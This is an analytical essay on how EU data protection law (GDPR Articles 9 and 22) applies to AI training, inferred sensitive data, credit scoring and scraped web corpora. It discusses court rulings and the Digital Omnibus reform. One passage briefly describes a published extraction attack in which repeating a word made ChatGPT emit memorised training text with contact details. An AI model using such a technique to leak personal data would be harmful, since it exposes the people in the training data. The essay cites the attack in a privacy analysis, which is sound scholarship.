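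### Surnames, postcodes and shopping records

Shopping records are the most similar to the pharmacy orders. Buying a glucose meter suggests diabetes, and a monthly gift to a mosque suggests that the donor is Muslim. If the lender trains on bank statements that contain such entries, it is probably processing special category data, even if it only wants to know how much people spend.

A surname can indicate ethnic origin, much as a partner's first name can indicate sexual orientation. The strength of this evidence varies by surname, from strong to almost none. If the lender estimates ethnicity from surnames and records the result, the data is more clearly sensitive, because the new entry states an ethnic origin. The prohibition on processing sensitive data does not depend on whether the estimate is correct.

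Postcodes are usually weaker evidence of ethnic origin, because people of different origins often live in the same district. But weak clues can become strong when combined, and the CJEU did not say how probable an inference must be for the data to count as sensitive.

Suppose that 10 percent of customers belong to an ethnic minority, so the odds that a given customer does are 1 to 9. Each clue multiplies the odds by a factor:

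new odds = old odds × (share of the minority with the clue ÷ share of everyone else with it)

If a postcode is twice as common among the minority as among other customers, the odds become 2 to 9. The table adds two more clues and assumes that, within each group, having one clue does not make the others more likely.

| What the lender knows | Factor | Chance that the customer belongs to the minority |
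|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 10% |
| Postcode | 2 | 18% |
| Postcode and a type of purchase | 5 | 53% |
| Postcode, purchase and surname | 10 | 92% |

This customer's ethnicity is hard to infer from the postcode alone but much easier to infer from the whole record. The court's reference to collation suggests that the whole record should be assessed. A lender therefore does not necessarily escape Article 9 by deleting the ethnicity column, because the remaining data can still reveal ethnicity. Deletion often fails to make a model fair for the same reason.

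If data reveal ethnic origin whenever they make a particular origin more or less likely, most training data about people are special category data. A CV would qualify because of the applicant's name, and a list of delivery addresses because of the neighbourhoods. The lender would need an exception for the postcodes it uses to send letters.

The two judgments do not compel that result. In both cases a specific fact about a person supported a specific conclusion, and neither case concerned a variable that makes a conclusion only slightly more likely. A later court could therefore require a stronger link without contradicting them. The court could hardly excuse a lender for having no interest in its borrowers' ethnicity, because the CJEU has already held that the controller's aim is irrelevant. A lender that trains on postcodes would do better to argue that postcodes are poor evidence of ethnicity.

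### The attempt to exclude inferences

The Commission considered a much narrower rule in a leaked draft of the Digital Omnibus, which the Austrian privacy organisation noyb analysed in *Text of the internal draft amendments on the GDPR and ePrivacy* (2025). Most of Article 9 would have applied only to data that "directly reveals" a sensitive characteristic of a specific person. The draft expressly excluded information obtained by comparison, cross-referencing, collation or deduction, the trade news site PYMNTS reported. This would have nearly reversed OT and Lindenapotheke. A statement like "I am Muslim" would have remained sensitive but a record of visits to a health clinic would not, according to Digital Watch's *The future of EU data protection under the Omnibus Package*.

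The best argument for a narrower rule is practical, since a controller can check whether it has a column for religion but cannot list everything a capable analyst might deduce from its records. The legal scholar Hannah Ruschemeier, who opposed the draft in *The Omnibus Package of the EU Commission* (2025), concedes that the present rule is hard to apply because AI can attribute a sensitive characteristic to someone from only a few data points. She finds it unhelpful to treat a food delivery to a psychiatric hospital the same way as the detailed health profiles that large platforms build.

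She objects that the draft would have helped the wrong companies. Large platforms can infer sensitive characteristics without asking for them, so the new wording would have freed them from Article 9, while a small care provider that records its patients' illnesses would have gained nothing. EDRi argues in *Why Digital Omnibus puts GDPR ePrivacy at risk* (2025) that modern discrimination works through inference, such as when an algorithm guesses that someone is pregnant or ill. A rule that covered only explicit statements would leave such guesses without special protection.

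Both sides have a point, but the draft's test handled the practical problem poorly because it would have treated a surname that identifies ethnic origin with near certainty the same as a postcode that barely changes the odds. A rule based on the strength of the inference, or on what the controller does with it, would address the psychiatric hospital example without exempting the health profiles. A rule based on what the controller does would need new legislation, since the CJEU has ruled out the controller's aim as a criterion.

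The Commission dropped the restriction before it published the proposal on 19 November 2025, according to *European Commission proposes significant reforms to GDPR, AI Act*, by the privacy professionals' association IAPP. Anu Talus, chair of the European Data Protection Board, said the next day that she was "quite relieved" (Newman, 2025, *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*). The broad reading therefore still applies.

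Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the member states agreed their position on the rest of the package on 21 October 2026, and that the European Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027. Negotiations on the final text can begin only after that.

### Sex, age and anonymous data

Sex and age are not on Article 9's list, so a lender using them in training needs only a legal basis under Article 6. If the lender relies on legitimate interests to check whether its model disadvantages women, the draft Digital Omnibus would strengthen its case, because under the explanatory text, detecting and removing bias counts in the lender's favour. The lender must still meet the GDPR's other duties, such as collecting no more data than necessary.

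However, the sex of both applicants on a joint mortgage application can suggest their sexual orientation, which is the same deduction as in OT. The applicants may be sisters or friends, but the CJEU does not require the deduction to be certain. A lender that trains on joint loans could therefore hold special category data even if no column records a category listed in Article 9.

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data, which Recital 26 describes as information that does not relate to an identifiable person. Whether someone is identifiable depends on all the means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time and technology available. Deleting the borrowers' names is seldom enough, since a postcode, an income and a date of birth may together identify one person. Records under code numbers are usually still personal data if someone holds the key linking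 the codes to people.

It is more contentious whether coded data are also personal data for a recipient without the key. The Commission proposed that the answer should depend on what each organisation can reasonably do to identify people. The Council refused to change the definition of personal data, although Rudl reports that it wants new rules on coded data to make AI training easier.

Some models can be trained on anonymous data. In the earlier postcode example, the software would produce the same weights if the individual records were replaced by a table of the number of borrowers and their average score for each of the four combinations of group and postcode. If each combination contains thousands of people, the table identifies none of them. But a lender that compiles the table from its own records has to process borrowers' ethnic origin first, and so needs an exception for that step.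 It avoids Article 9 only if someone else, such as a national statistics office, has already lawfully produced the table.

Summary tables are not enough to train a neural network that learns from individual photographs or CVs. Invented examples can sometimes replace real ones, like those Karvonen and Marks used to find the directions that represent race and gender in language models. An invented candidate is not an identifiable person, so the GDPR does not apply to the label that gives the candidate's ethnic origin.

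## Automated decisions based on sensitive data

Article 9 of the GDPR covers every use of special category data, including training. Article 22(4) adds a narrower rule, which forbids most decisions made by software alone if they are "based on" such data. A lender that can lawfully train a model on ethnic origin must therefore still check whether the model's loan refusals are based on ethnic origin.

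### When software decides alone

Article 22(1) protects people from decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such processing includes profiling, which means automatically using personal data to evaluate someone, for instance to predict their reliability, health or economic situation.

The CJEU first interpreted Article 22 of the GDPR in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers call SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. The court set three conditions for the article to apply: a decision exists, automated processing alone produced it, and its effects on the person are legal or similarly serious. Refusing a benefit or cancelling a contract has legal effects. Recital 71 gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a decision the article covers.

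Article 22 does not apply if an employee really makes the lending decision, for example by treating the score as one consideration among several, however much ethnicity contributed to the score. In guidelines from 2017, the EU's data protection authorities required meaningful involvement and "not a token review", as Rijo (2026) notes in *Explaining automated decision-making*. An employee who confirms whatever the screen shows does not count. Zuiderveen Borgesius points out that the risk of discrimination is often similar whether or not a person takes part, because staff may follow a computer's advice to limit their own responsibility.

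The article permits solely automated decisions only when the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises it, or when the person explicitly consents. If the lender relies on the contract or on consent, the applicant must at least be able to state their view, contest the result and have a human step in.

*Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018) described Article 22 as a right to stop the processing unless a human reviews the decision. The CJEU went further in SCHUFA and held that Article 22(1) is a prohibition, which applies even if nobody invokes it. Rijo reports that the Commission later tried to change that reading. A compromise text that the Council's presidency explained in *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) would keep the prohibition but make the contract exception easier to use, because an automated decision could be "necessary" for a contract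 even if a human could have made it. The reform is not yet law, so the present wording applies.

### The extra bar for sensitive data

Under Article 22(4), an otherwise permitted automated decision may be based on special category data only if the person has explicitly consented to the use of the data, or if the use is necessary for a substantial public interest laid down in EU or national law. Suitable safeguards must be in place in both cases.

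The other eight exceptions in Article 9 do not permit automated decisions based on sensitive data. A lender may store a politician's party membership because the politician made it public, but may not automatically refuse a loan because of it. The contract exception may allow the lender to automate loan decisions, but the lender still needs explicit consent to use health data in them. That consent must be freely given, which is doubtful if the applicant cannot get the loan without it.

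Article 22(4) does not cover sex or age, because it refers to the list in Article 9, which includes neither. The United Kingdom has relaxed its general rule on automated decisions but kept a similar distinction. Rijo writes that since February 2026 it has permitted significant automated decisions, subject to safeguards, except where special category data is involved.

Under Recital 71, controllers should use appropriate statistical procedures, minimise errors and prevent discriminatory effects based on ethnic origin, political opinion, religion, trade union membership, genetic or health status or sexual orientation. Its list, like the one in Article 9, leaves out sex and age.

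A recital explains the purpose of a law but does not bind anyone, so an applicant cannot sue a lender for breaching recital 71. But courts use recitals to interpret the articles. In SCHUFA, the CJEU relied on recital 71 when it held that a national law authorising automated decisions must oblige controllers to prevent discriminatory effects.

### When the score is the decision

SCHUFA scores how likely people are to meet their payment commitments and supplies the scores to banks and other businesses. A lender refused a loan to a woman whom the court calls OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. When she asked how SCHUFA arrived at her score, it described its method in broad terms but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

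The CJEU rejected that division of labour and held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, an insufficient score almost always led banks to refuse the loan. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, Article 22 would not apply to the agency, and the bank could not explain the score because it generally does not know how the agency calculated it.

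As the lawyer Boardman notes in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, the agency must now comply, not just the lender. Suppose a company trains a credit model and scores applicants for 20 banks, which turn away nearly everyone below a certain score. The company needs one of the three exceptions for its scores, and it must also satisfy Article 22(4) if it bases them on special category data. The contract exception fits awkwardly because the applicant wants a contract with the bank, not the company. But Article 22 refers to a contract with "a data controller", so the company could argue that a contract with the bank is enough.

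A company that only sells the model for banks to run themselves is in a different position, because it does not calculate any applicant's score. The SCHUFA ruling also does not make training a decision, because training produces weights, and nobody is refused a loan until someone applies them to an applicant.

In February 2025, the CJEU ruled on the case of an Austrian customer whom Dun & Bradstreet had scored for a mobile phone company. According to *Explaining Credit Scores*, the court again treated the calculation of the score as the automated decision. heise online reports in *ECJ* that people must also be able to understand which of their data were used in the decision and how. A company that claims trade secrecy must submit that claim to the competent authority or court.

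Regulators and national courts have since applied these rulings. In September 2025 the Austrian data protection authority barred the credit agency KSV1870 from scoring a complainant for automated decisions without the complainant's consent, according to datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*. In October 2026 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that SCHUFA must explain how it weighs each type of data, and sent four cases back to a court in Dresden, as Rijo (2026) reports in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*. Westphal (2025) reports in *Scope of GDPR curbs on automated credit scoring* that another Austrian dispute led to a further reference to the CJEU on how far Article 22 covers online retailers that score their customers' credit risk.

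Germany also has a new law on scoring, in force since 20 November 2026. The country's data protection authorities explain in *Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten* (2026) that it creates an exception to Article 22's prohibition but does not provide a legal basis for processing the data. An agency still needs one under Article 6, even if its scores are not automated decisions.

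### The minimal and maximal readings

Two years before the GDPR took effect, Goodman and Flaxman (2016) asked in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"* which variables a developer would have to remove to comply with Article 22(4) and recital 71. They distinguished two interpretations that writers still repeat. Under the minimal interpretation, the rules cover only variables that state a sensitive attribute outright, such as a column for ethnic origin. Under the maximal interpretation, they also cover every variable that correlates with such an attribute.

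Goodman and Flaxman consider the minimal interpretation ineffective, because location and other proxies still carry information about ethnicity, as in the earlier postcode example.

Goodman and Flaxman consider the maximal interpretation infeasible, because a model without any variables correlated with sensitive data may be virtually useless. Yang and Dobbie later met the same problem in the New York data. In a large data set, developers may not be able to find all the correlations. Goodman and Flaxman cite Deloitte consultants who said they could use shopping histories and thousands of other sources to predict a life insurance applicant's health about as accurately as a medical exam.

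They also describe a problem that removing variables does not solve, which they call uncertainty bias. In their simulation, a lender has data on 500 people, all of whom have a 95 percent chance of repaying, whatever their race. The lender calculates a range of plausible values for each applicant's chance of repaying and, to be cautious, lends only if the bottom of the range is above 90 percent. The range is wider for groups with fewer people in the data. White applicants always got loans, but non-white applicants got none when they made up less than 30 percent of the population.

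Deleting race would solve this simple version of the problem, because the model could no longer tell the groups apart. But real models combine occupation, location and spending, and Goodman and Flaxman point out that some combinations will have very few past cases. So a cautious lender could still turn away members of a minority whose circumstances are unusual in its data.

The CJEU's rulings on inferred sensitive data have made the choice between the two interpretations less stark than it was in 2016. The rulings should also apply to Article 22(4), because it takes its categories from Article 9(1). They are hard to reconcile with the minimal interpretation, since the name of someone's partner counted as sensitive data without stating a sexual orientation. They do not require the maximal interpretation either, because a weak correlation may not allow anyone to deduce anything about a particular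 person.

Both interpretations also concern the variables a model receives, and neither resolves the case where developers use ethnicity to fit the weights and then withhold it from the model's inputs.

### What a decision is based on

Suppose the lender's software decides every application without human involvement, and the lender has neither the applicants' explicit consent nor a public-interest law to rely on. To show that a refusal breaches Article 22(4), an applicant must establish that the data in question are special category data and that the decision is based on them.

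"Based on" can have a narrow or a wide meaning. In the narrow sense, a decision is based on sensitive data if the applicant's own sensitive data are used to calculate their score. In the wide sense, it is based on sensitive data if such data about anyone influenced the rule that produced the score. In SCHUFA, the Court of Justice repeated the substance of Article 22(4) without interpreting "based on", and no court appears to have chosen between the two meanings. The table applies both meanings to four versions of the lender.

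| How the lender uses ethnicity | Based on sensitive data, narrow sense | Based on sensitive data, wide sense |
|---|---|---|
| As an input | Yes | Yes |
| To fit the weights only | No | Yes |
| Through a proxy as an input | If the proxy reveals ethnicity | If the proxy reveals ethnicity |
| To check the results only | No | No, unless the check changes the model |

**Ethnicity as an input.** Ethnic origin is a special category of data under Article 9, and the applicant's entry helps determine the score, so the score is based partly on special category data. A partial basis appears to be enough, even if the lender objects that income and debts counted for far more, because Article 22(4) does not include the word "solely" before "special categories", although Article 22(1) uses it for automated processing.

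A harder case is an applicant whose income is so low that the model would have refused them whatever their ethnicity. Ethnicity was still part of the calculation. If a decision were based on ethnicity only when ethnicity changed the outcome, the lender would have to recalculate each decision with a different ethnicity to find out whether it was lawful.

**Ethnicity in the weights only.** The training data are clearly sensitive, so only the second premise is in dispute. The case for the wide sense is that the ethnicity data can change who gets a loan. In the postcode example, suppose the two groups are ethnic groups and the lender approves everyone with a score of at least 64. An applicant in postcode A gets 65 and is approved if the developers fitted the model with the group and averaged it out, but gets 62 and is refused if they deleted the group before training. Article 22(4) does not expressly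 require the sensitive data to be the applicant's own. In SCHUFA, the CJEU also refused to treat an influential earlier step as mere preparation, because that would have let companies circumvent the article.

That analogy is weaker than it looks. The earlier step in SCHUFA was a score about the same person the bank then refused, and without the ruling Article 22 would not have covered the agency. Training on ethnicity leaves no similar gap in the GDPR, because Article 9 already applies to it.

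The exceptions also fit the narrow sense better. Article 22(4) allows such decisions if the data subject has consented to the processing of the sensitive data. If the decision were based on past borrowers' data, the relevant consent would be theirs, and an applicant's own consent to an automated decision would not be enough. The right to an explanation likewise concerns which of the applicant's data the lender used.

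The wording of SCHUFA also gives some support to the narrow sense. The CJEU noted that scoring assigns people to a group whose members have behaved in a certain way, which requires data about others, yet it described the score as "based on personal data relating to a person". This is weak evidence, because the court was repeating the question it had been asked. On balance, a decision by this version of the lender is probably not based on sensitive data, but no court has ruled on the point.

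The answer could change if the permitted inputs reveal ethnicity almost perfectly. A network that infers ethnicity from a photograph, as Lohaus and colleagues' networks did with sex, may use the applicant's ethnicity even without a field for it. The applicant could then argue that the photograph is the sensitive input, which would make the case about proxies.

**A proxy as an input.** The second premise is easy to establish because the postcode enters the score, but the first is contested. A postcode that barely changes the odds that someone belongs to a minority is probably not special category data on its own, whereas a whole record that identifies ethnicity with 92 percent probability probably is. A lender that estimates ethnicity and feeds the estimate into the model is effectively using ethnicity as an input, even if the estimate is wrong.

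The law is less clear when a record reveals a sensitive attribute but the model uses the record for something else. For example, a bank statement may show a monthly gift to a mosque, while the model uses only total spending, which includes the gift. On a strict view, the decision is based on data that reveal religion, so the lender needs explicit consent. This view would bring back much of the trouble with the maximal interpretation, because many automated credit decisions use bank statements.

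On a more lenient view, a decision is based on sensitive data only if the sensitive information itself affects the score. Abootalebi and colleagues' method for insurance pricing could help to measure this, because it separates a variable's direct effect from its effect as a proxy. However, Article 9 applies whatever the controller's aim, and a court may not want a looser test in Article 22(4), which is supposed to add protection. The lenient view does give the words "based on" a distinct meaning, since the drafters could have written Article 22(4) to forbid automated decisions that merely involve sensitive data. No court has decided between these views.

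Until November 2026, German law had a separate rule for addresses, the most obvious proxy. Businesses could not use a score calculated exclusively from address data when deciding on a contract. They could combine the address with other information if they told the person beforehand. The rule applied whether or not the address revealed anyone's ethnicity.

**Ethnicity for checking only.** If the lender compares approval rates by ethnic group but does not change the model, every applicant gets the score they would have got without the check, so the second premise fails in both senses. The lender still needs an exception under Article 9 to run the check, but Article 22(4) does not prohibit it.

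If the lender finds a gap and refits the model to narrow it, ethnicity has influenced the weights, so on the wide reading the decisions are based on ethnicity. They are also based on it in this sense if the lender trains ten models without ethnicity and picks the one with the smallest gap. A lender could then lawfully measure discrimination, but would need an exception under Article 22(4) to automate decisions with the corrected model. This is a further reason to prefer the narrow reading, since under recital 71 controllers should prevent discriminatory effects. If the lender sets a separate approval threshold for each group, it needs every applicant's ethnicity to decide, and both premises hold on either reading.

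## Sensitive data swept up in large training collections

Developers of large language models often do not know what sensitive data they are collecting, unlike a lender that adds a column for ethnic origin to its loan records. They scrape text from billions of web pages, using software that follows links and copies what it finds. They only want examples of written language, but the pages include forum posts about a diagnosis, parish newsletters that thank volunteers by name and wedding announcements for two men.

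*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong et al., 2025) examined 0.1 percent of CommonPool, a public collection of 12.8 billion captioned images from the web. That sample contained more than 800 job application documents from real people, some of which disclosed the applicant's disability or race.

Suppose one page in 10,000 reveals something sensitive about an identifiable person. The chance that a collection of n pages contains no such page is

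(1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

For 100,000 pages this is about 0.005 percent, and developers of language models collect far more pages. A rule that applies as soon as a collection contains one sensitive item therefore applies to practically every large collection of web text.

### One sensitive item in the set

The CJEU came close to such a rule in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023). The German competition authority had forbidden Facebook to combine users' account data with records of their visits to other websites and apps without the users' consent. Visits to some of those sites, such as dating services and the pages of political parties, reveal sensitive information about the user. The court held that linking such visits to a user's account can count as processing special category data.

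It also found that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them at the time of collection, Article 9 prohibits processing the set if it "contains at least one sensitive data item" and no exception applies.

On a strict reading, this makes most training on scraped text unlawful in the EU. Developers copy whole pages, so they need an exception that covers the entire collection. They cannot ask everyone mentioned on billions of pages for consent. The exception for data that people have manifestly made public does not cover what others write about them. The CJEU also interpreted that exception narrowly in the same judgment. For example, pressing a "like" button makes information manifestly public only if the user has explicitly chosen to show it to an unlimited number of people.

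The reading also affects the lender that trains a model on bank statements, because one monthly gift to a mosque could bring all the statements under Article 9.

Much depends on what counts as a "set" of data. The Meta case concerned the browsing of individual account holders, so a set might mean the data collected about one user. The prohibition would then cover the statements of the customer who made the gift, but not those of the other 49,999 borrowers. This narrower meaning would help the lender more than the developer of a language model, who would still hold millions of pages covered by the prohibition without knowing which ones they were.

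The judgment also applies only if the company cannot separate the data when it collects them, and developers can filter out some sensitive pages. If 1 percent of a collection of 1 billion pages contained sensitive data, a filter that caught 99 percent of those pages and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the others would remove 9.9 million pages of each kind. It would leave 100,000 sensitive pages among some 980 million. If the developer cannot separate these either, the strict reading still brings the whole remaining collection under Article 9.

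### The search engine precedent

Search engines have a similar problem, because they index whatever others publish. In *GC and Others* (2019), four people had asked Google to remove links from the results for their names, and Google had refused. The linked pages included a satirical photomontage of a politician, an article naming a man as a spokesman for the Church of Scientology, and reports of a conviction for sexual assaults on children.

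The CJEU held that Article 9's prohibition on processing sensitive data applies to search engines, but only within the operator's responsibilities, powers and capabilities. In practice, when the person concerned asks for a link to be removed, the operator has to check whether it may keep it. Google could hardly run a search engine if it needed an exception before indexing any sensitive page.

The lenient reading extends this to AI training. Developers would not have to remove sensitive data from their collections beforehand, but they would have to act when someone objects. Supporters of this reading can point out that the CJEU did not overrule *GC and Others* in the Meta case, and that the court has been willing to adapt Article 9 to what an operator can do.

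The comparison has weaknesses, however. A duty that begins with a request protects people only if they can find out that there is something to request and the company can then act on it. People can search Google for their own name, but they can't look through a training collection. Google can also remove a link without changing the rest of its index, whereas deleting a page after training doesn't change the model's weights.

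### The Cologne ruling on Meta's AI training

In April 2025 Meta announced that it would train its AI on public posts by adult Facebook and Instagram users in the EU, starting on 27 May. The consumer association of North Rhine-Westphalia applied for an emergency injunction. The Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused it on 23 May.

The court accepted legitimate interests as the legal basis. In its view, Meta needed large amounts of data that nobody could reliably anonymise, and no less intrusive method would have worked as well. It also considered that users could object or make their posts private, and that Meta removed direct identifiers such as names and email addresses.

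The judges acknowledged that the posts would include sensitive data. If users had published such data about themselves, the exception for manifestly public data applied. But users also write about other people. A woman might post that her brother has cancer, for example, when he has not made this public himself. For people like him, the court relied on *GC and Others* and held that the prohibition applies only once they ask for their data to be removed from the post or the training data.

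This is the weakest part of the ruling, because the brother may not have a Facebook account and may never learn of the post. The ruling is also less useful to companies that scrape other people's websites. Meta knows which account published a post and its privacy settings, but a scraper often cannot tell whether the author of a forum post is describing their own illness. The judges also made only a summary examination, as is usual in emergency proceedings, and did not refer the question to the CJEU.

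Two later rulings leave the question open. In August 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Schleswig-Holstein rejected a Dutch foundation's application to stop the same training. It found that the matter was not urgent, so it did not have to decide whether the training was lawful.

In December 2025 the CJEU decided *Russmedia*, a case about a Romanian website for classified advertisements. Someone had posted a false advertisement claiming that a woman offered sexual services, with her photographs and telephone number. The operator removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other sites had already copied it. The CJEU held that an operator that knows or should know that users may post advertisements containing sensitive data must identify them before publication. It must then refuse to publish them unless the advertiser is the person whose sensitive data they contain or an exception applies.

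Developers also know that scraped text contains sensitive data, so *Russmedia* makes the Cologne court's approach harder to defend. But the analogy is incomplete, because the website in *Russmedia* published advertisements one at a time and could hold each one back. A court could still accept that developers cannot check all of the billions of existing pages they copy.

### Whether a trained model contains personal data

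Developers might delete their training data once the model is finished. But if the model itself contains personal data, storing a copy of the model counts as processing, and the GDPR applies to everyone who stores one.

The lender's small model from the postcode example contains none. It has two numbers, a starting score of 68 and a deduction of 6 for postcode A, and nobody can work out any one borrower's record from averages over thousands of people. Now suppose the lender adds a third postcode, C, where it has had a single borrower, with a score of 41. The best formula becomes:

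score = 68 − 6 × (in postcode A) − 27 × (in postcode C)

Anyone who knows that she was the only borrower in C can calculate her score, because 68 − 27 = 41.

Language models have billions of weights and can retain rare passages from their training data. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr and colleagues told ChatGPT to repeat one word forever. After a while it stopped repeating and sometimes produced training text, including people's contact details. They recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages for about $200.

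The data protection authority of Hamburg nevertheless argued in a discussion paper of July 2024 that language models do not store personal data. During training, software splits text into fragments, often shorter than a word, and adjusts the model's weights to reflect how the fragments relate to one another. In the authority's view, no fragment or weight contains information about a particular person. It accepts that the GDPR applies to personal data that can appear in the output, but argues that people cannot demand access to the model or the erasure of their data from it.

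The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national authorities, took a different view in Opinion 28/2024, adopted that December. It said authorities must assess each model individually. A model trained on personal data is anonymous only if there is an insignificant risk both that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training data from the model, and that its answers could reveal such data, whether or not the user was trying to obtain them. Authorities must judge these risks by the means that someone is reasonably likely to use, as with any claim that data are anonymous.

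The EDPB's approach is more convincing. Like a model, an encrypted address book consists of numbers that mean nothing individually, but it still contains addresses for anyone who can decrypt it. Because researchers have attacked a model at a cost of only $200, it is hard to maintain the Hamburg authority's view that such attacks are too laborious to count as a reasonably likely means of identifying people. However, developers have since made their models more resistant, and whether an attack is reasonably likely may differ between models.

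Courts in copyright cases have disagreed on the related question of whether a model contains copies of the works it was trained on. In November 2025 a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics they could reproduce. The same month, the High Court in London held that the image model Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy, because it did not store its training images. Neither court interpreted the GDPR.

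### Using a model after unlawful training

The EDPB and the Hamburg authority differ on whether the lender may use a language model to read applicants' letters if the model's developer had no legal basis for the training.

| After unlawful training | EDPB | Hamburg authority |
|---|---|---|
| The developer uses a model that contains personal data | Depends on the case; the use may be unlawful too | Does not arise, because language models contain no personal data |
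| The lender uses such a model | The lender should first have assessed how the developer trained it | Lawful if the lender's own inputs and outputs comply |
| Someone uses a model that is truly anonymous | The unlawful training does not affect the use | The unlawful training does not affect the use |

According to the EDPB, how thoroughly the lender must check depends on the risks to the people in the training data. The lender should ask where the data came from and whether an authority or court has found an infringement. The authorities can fine the developer or order it to delete the data set. They can also order it to delete the model if milder measures are not enough.

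The EDPB did not analyse Article 9 in this opinion, but the article makes the dispute more important. If a model contains sensitive data and the lender runs a copy on its own computers, the lender is storing sensitive data about strangers. It would need its own exception, because the developer's would not cover it. If the Hamburg authority is right, the lender needs no exception to store the model.

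### The proposed exception for leftover data

The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would legislate on scraped data. A new Article 9(2)(k) would permit processing special category data in developing and operating AI systems and models, subject to the conditions in a new Article 9(5).

ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* (2026) summarises these conditions as three steps. Developers must take measures to avoid collecting sensitive data. They must erase any that they find anyway. If erasure would take disproportionate effort, they must instead prevent the data from appearing in outputs or reaching third parties. The Commission's wording covers sensitive data in a model as well as in a data set, so it assumes, unlike the Hamburg authority, that a model can contain them.

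The proposal combines parts of both readings. Developers would need an exception, as under the strict reading, but a few overlooked items would not make the whole collection unlawful. Unlike the Cologne court, the Commission would not make protection depend on a request.

The member states narrowed the exception. In April 2026 the presidency of the Council of the European Union suggested limiting it to "incidental and residual" processing, meaning that the data got into the collection unintentionally and remained there despite the developer's precautions. ztfr.eu describes three further changes in the Council's drafts as of mid-2026:

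- Developers could keep sensitive data only if erasure was impossible or manifestly disproportionate, and could not use them for anything else.
- They would have to check regularly that their safeguards worked.
- They would have to document the safeguards and the results throughout the system's life.

Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Daten-Omnibus* that the position the member states adopted on 21 October 2026 keeps the limit to incidental and residual data and forbids deliberate collection. Companies that find sensitive data must delete them or, if that is technically impossible, keep them out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

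The strongest argument for the exception is that the strict reading is implausible. It would outlaw almost every large language model in Europe, including those whose developers filtered their data carefully. Such a ban would go unenforced and so protect no one. Under the exception, an authority could at least ask a developer what it had filtered, how well the filter worked and what happened to the rest. ztfr.eu objects that the drafts leave important terms such as "disproportionate effort" undefined and give little guidance on how to erase data from a trained model.

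In comments published in the Council of the European Union's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B*, Latvia raised the more basic objection that an exception for a single technology undermines the GDPR's principle of treating all technologies alike. A historian's archive, for example, may also contain sensitive data that nobody looked for, but the exception would cover it only if the archive was used to build AI.

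The wording is not limited to language models, so the lender could also try to use the exception for its bank statements. It would have to remove data it does not need, such as the names of payees, and could then argue that the occasional record of a gift to a mosque was left over.

The exception is poorly suited to proxies. A surname or a detailed shopping record may reveal ethnic origin and also improve the model's predictions. Because the lender is training on such data deliberately, it has not overlooked them and would probably still need consent or another existing exception.

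### Finding sensitive data means processing it

To delete every page about someone's illness, a developer first has to find those pages. Developers usually run a second model, a classifier, over the whole collection to estimate whether each page contains sensitive data. Both the search and the deletion count as processing, so both require an exception. On the strict reading, a developer without one is not allowed even to remove sensitive data from its collection.

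The search can also create a new risk by making sensitive data easier to find. A billion unsorted pages may mention thousands of people with HIV, but a list of the pages the classifier flagged would make those people much easier to identify. Developers can reduce this risk by deleting each flagged page immediately instead of keeping a list. They can also train the classifier on invented examples, so they do not need to assemble real medical histories.

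The proposed exception would resolve most of the paradox. Because Article 9(5) requires developers to avoid and remove sensitive data, the searches needed to comply should count as permitted processing.

Developers have to remove sensitive data only once they identify it, which gives them a reason not to look very hard. The duty to avoid collecting such data counters this incentive, as would the regular checks in the Council's drafts. How well these measures work depends on the standard of filtering the authorities demand.

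No filter can find everything that the CJEU counts as sensitive, because in the cases on partners' names and pharmacy orders the court included information that can be deduced. A classifier that reads one page at a time may recognise "I have diabetes" but will miss a diagnosis that can be deduced only by combining a forum post with a username on another site.

Filtering can also make a model worse for the people it is supposed to protect. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge et al., 2021) examines C4, a widely used collection of web text whose developers had removed every page containing a word from a list of obscenities. The filter disproportionately removed text by and about minorities. Pages that mentioned gay or lesbian people were among the most likely to be removed, although many were inoffensive. A filter designed to remove data about sexual orientation would target such pages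 deliberately, and the model would learn about gay people only from the pages the filter missed.

### Legitimate interests and the dispute over Article 88c

Developers who have an exception under Article 9 still need a legal basis under Article 6. The Commission proposed a new Article 88c to confirm that they can rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI. The proposal would have given people an unconditional right to object.

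The clause disappeared from the negotiations and then returned. According to the slides *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, considered the clause unnecessary in an opinion of February 2026. They also asked for a clearer limit on the exception for sensitive data.

By June the Council's draft no longer contained Article 88c. Denmark complained in the Council of the European Union's *Comments on the Presidency revised compromise text (P2B, GDPR, e-privacy/cookies, cyber)* (2026) that it was now difficult to see any real simplification for AI. Truth on the Market, which had recommended both the clause and the exception for sensitive data, also regretted the change in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). Ireland, which held the next presidency, restored the clause,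 now called Article 88bis, in a compromise of 3 September, according to Tar's *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise* (2026).

In its statement *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), ETUCE, the European federation of teachers' unions, urged governments to reject it. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that the Irish minister Helen McEntee defended the agreement as a whole, saying it would simplify the rules while "maintaining high standards for data privacy and citizens' rights".

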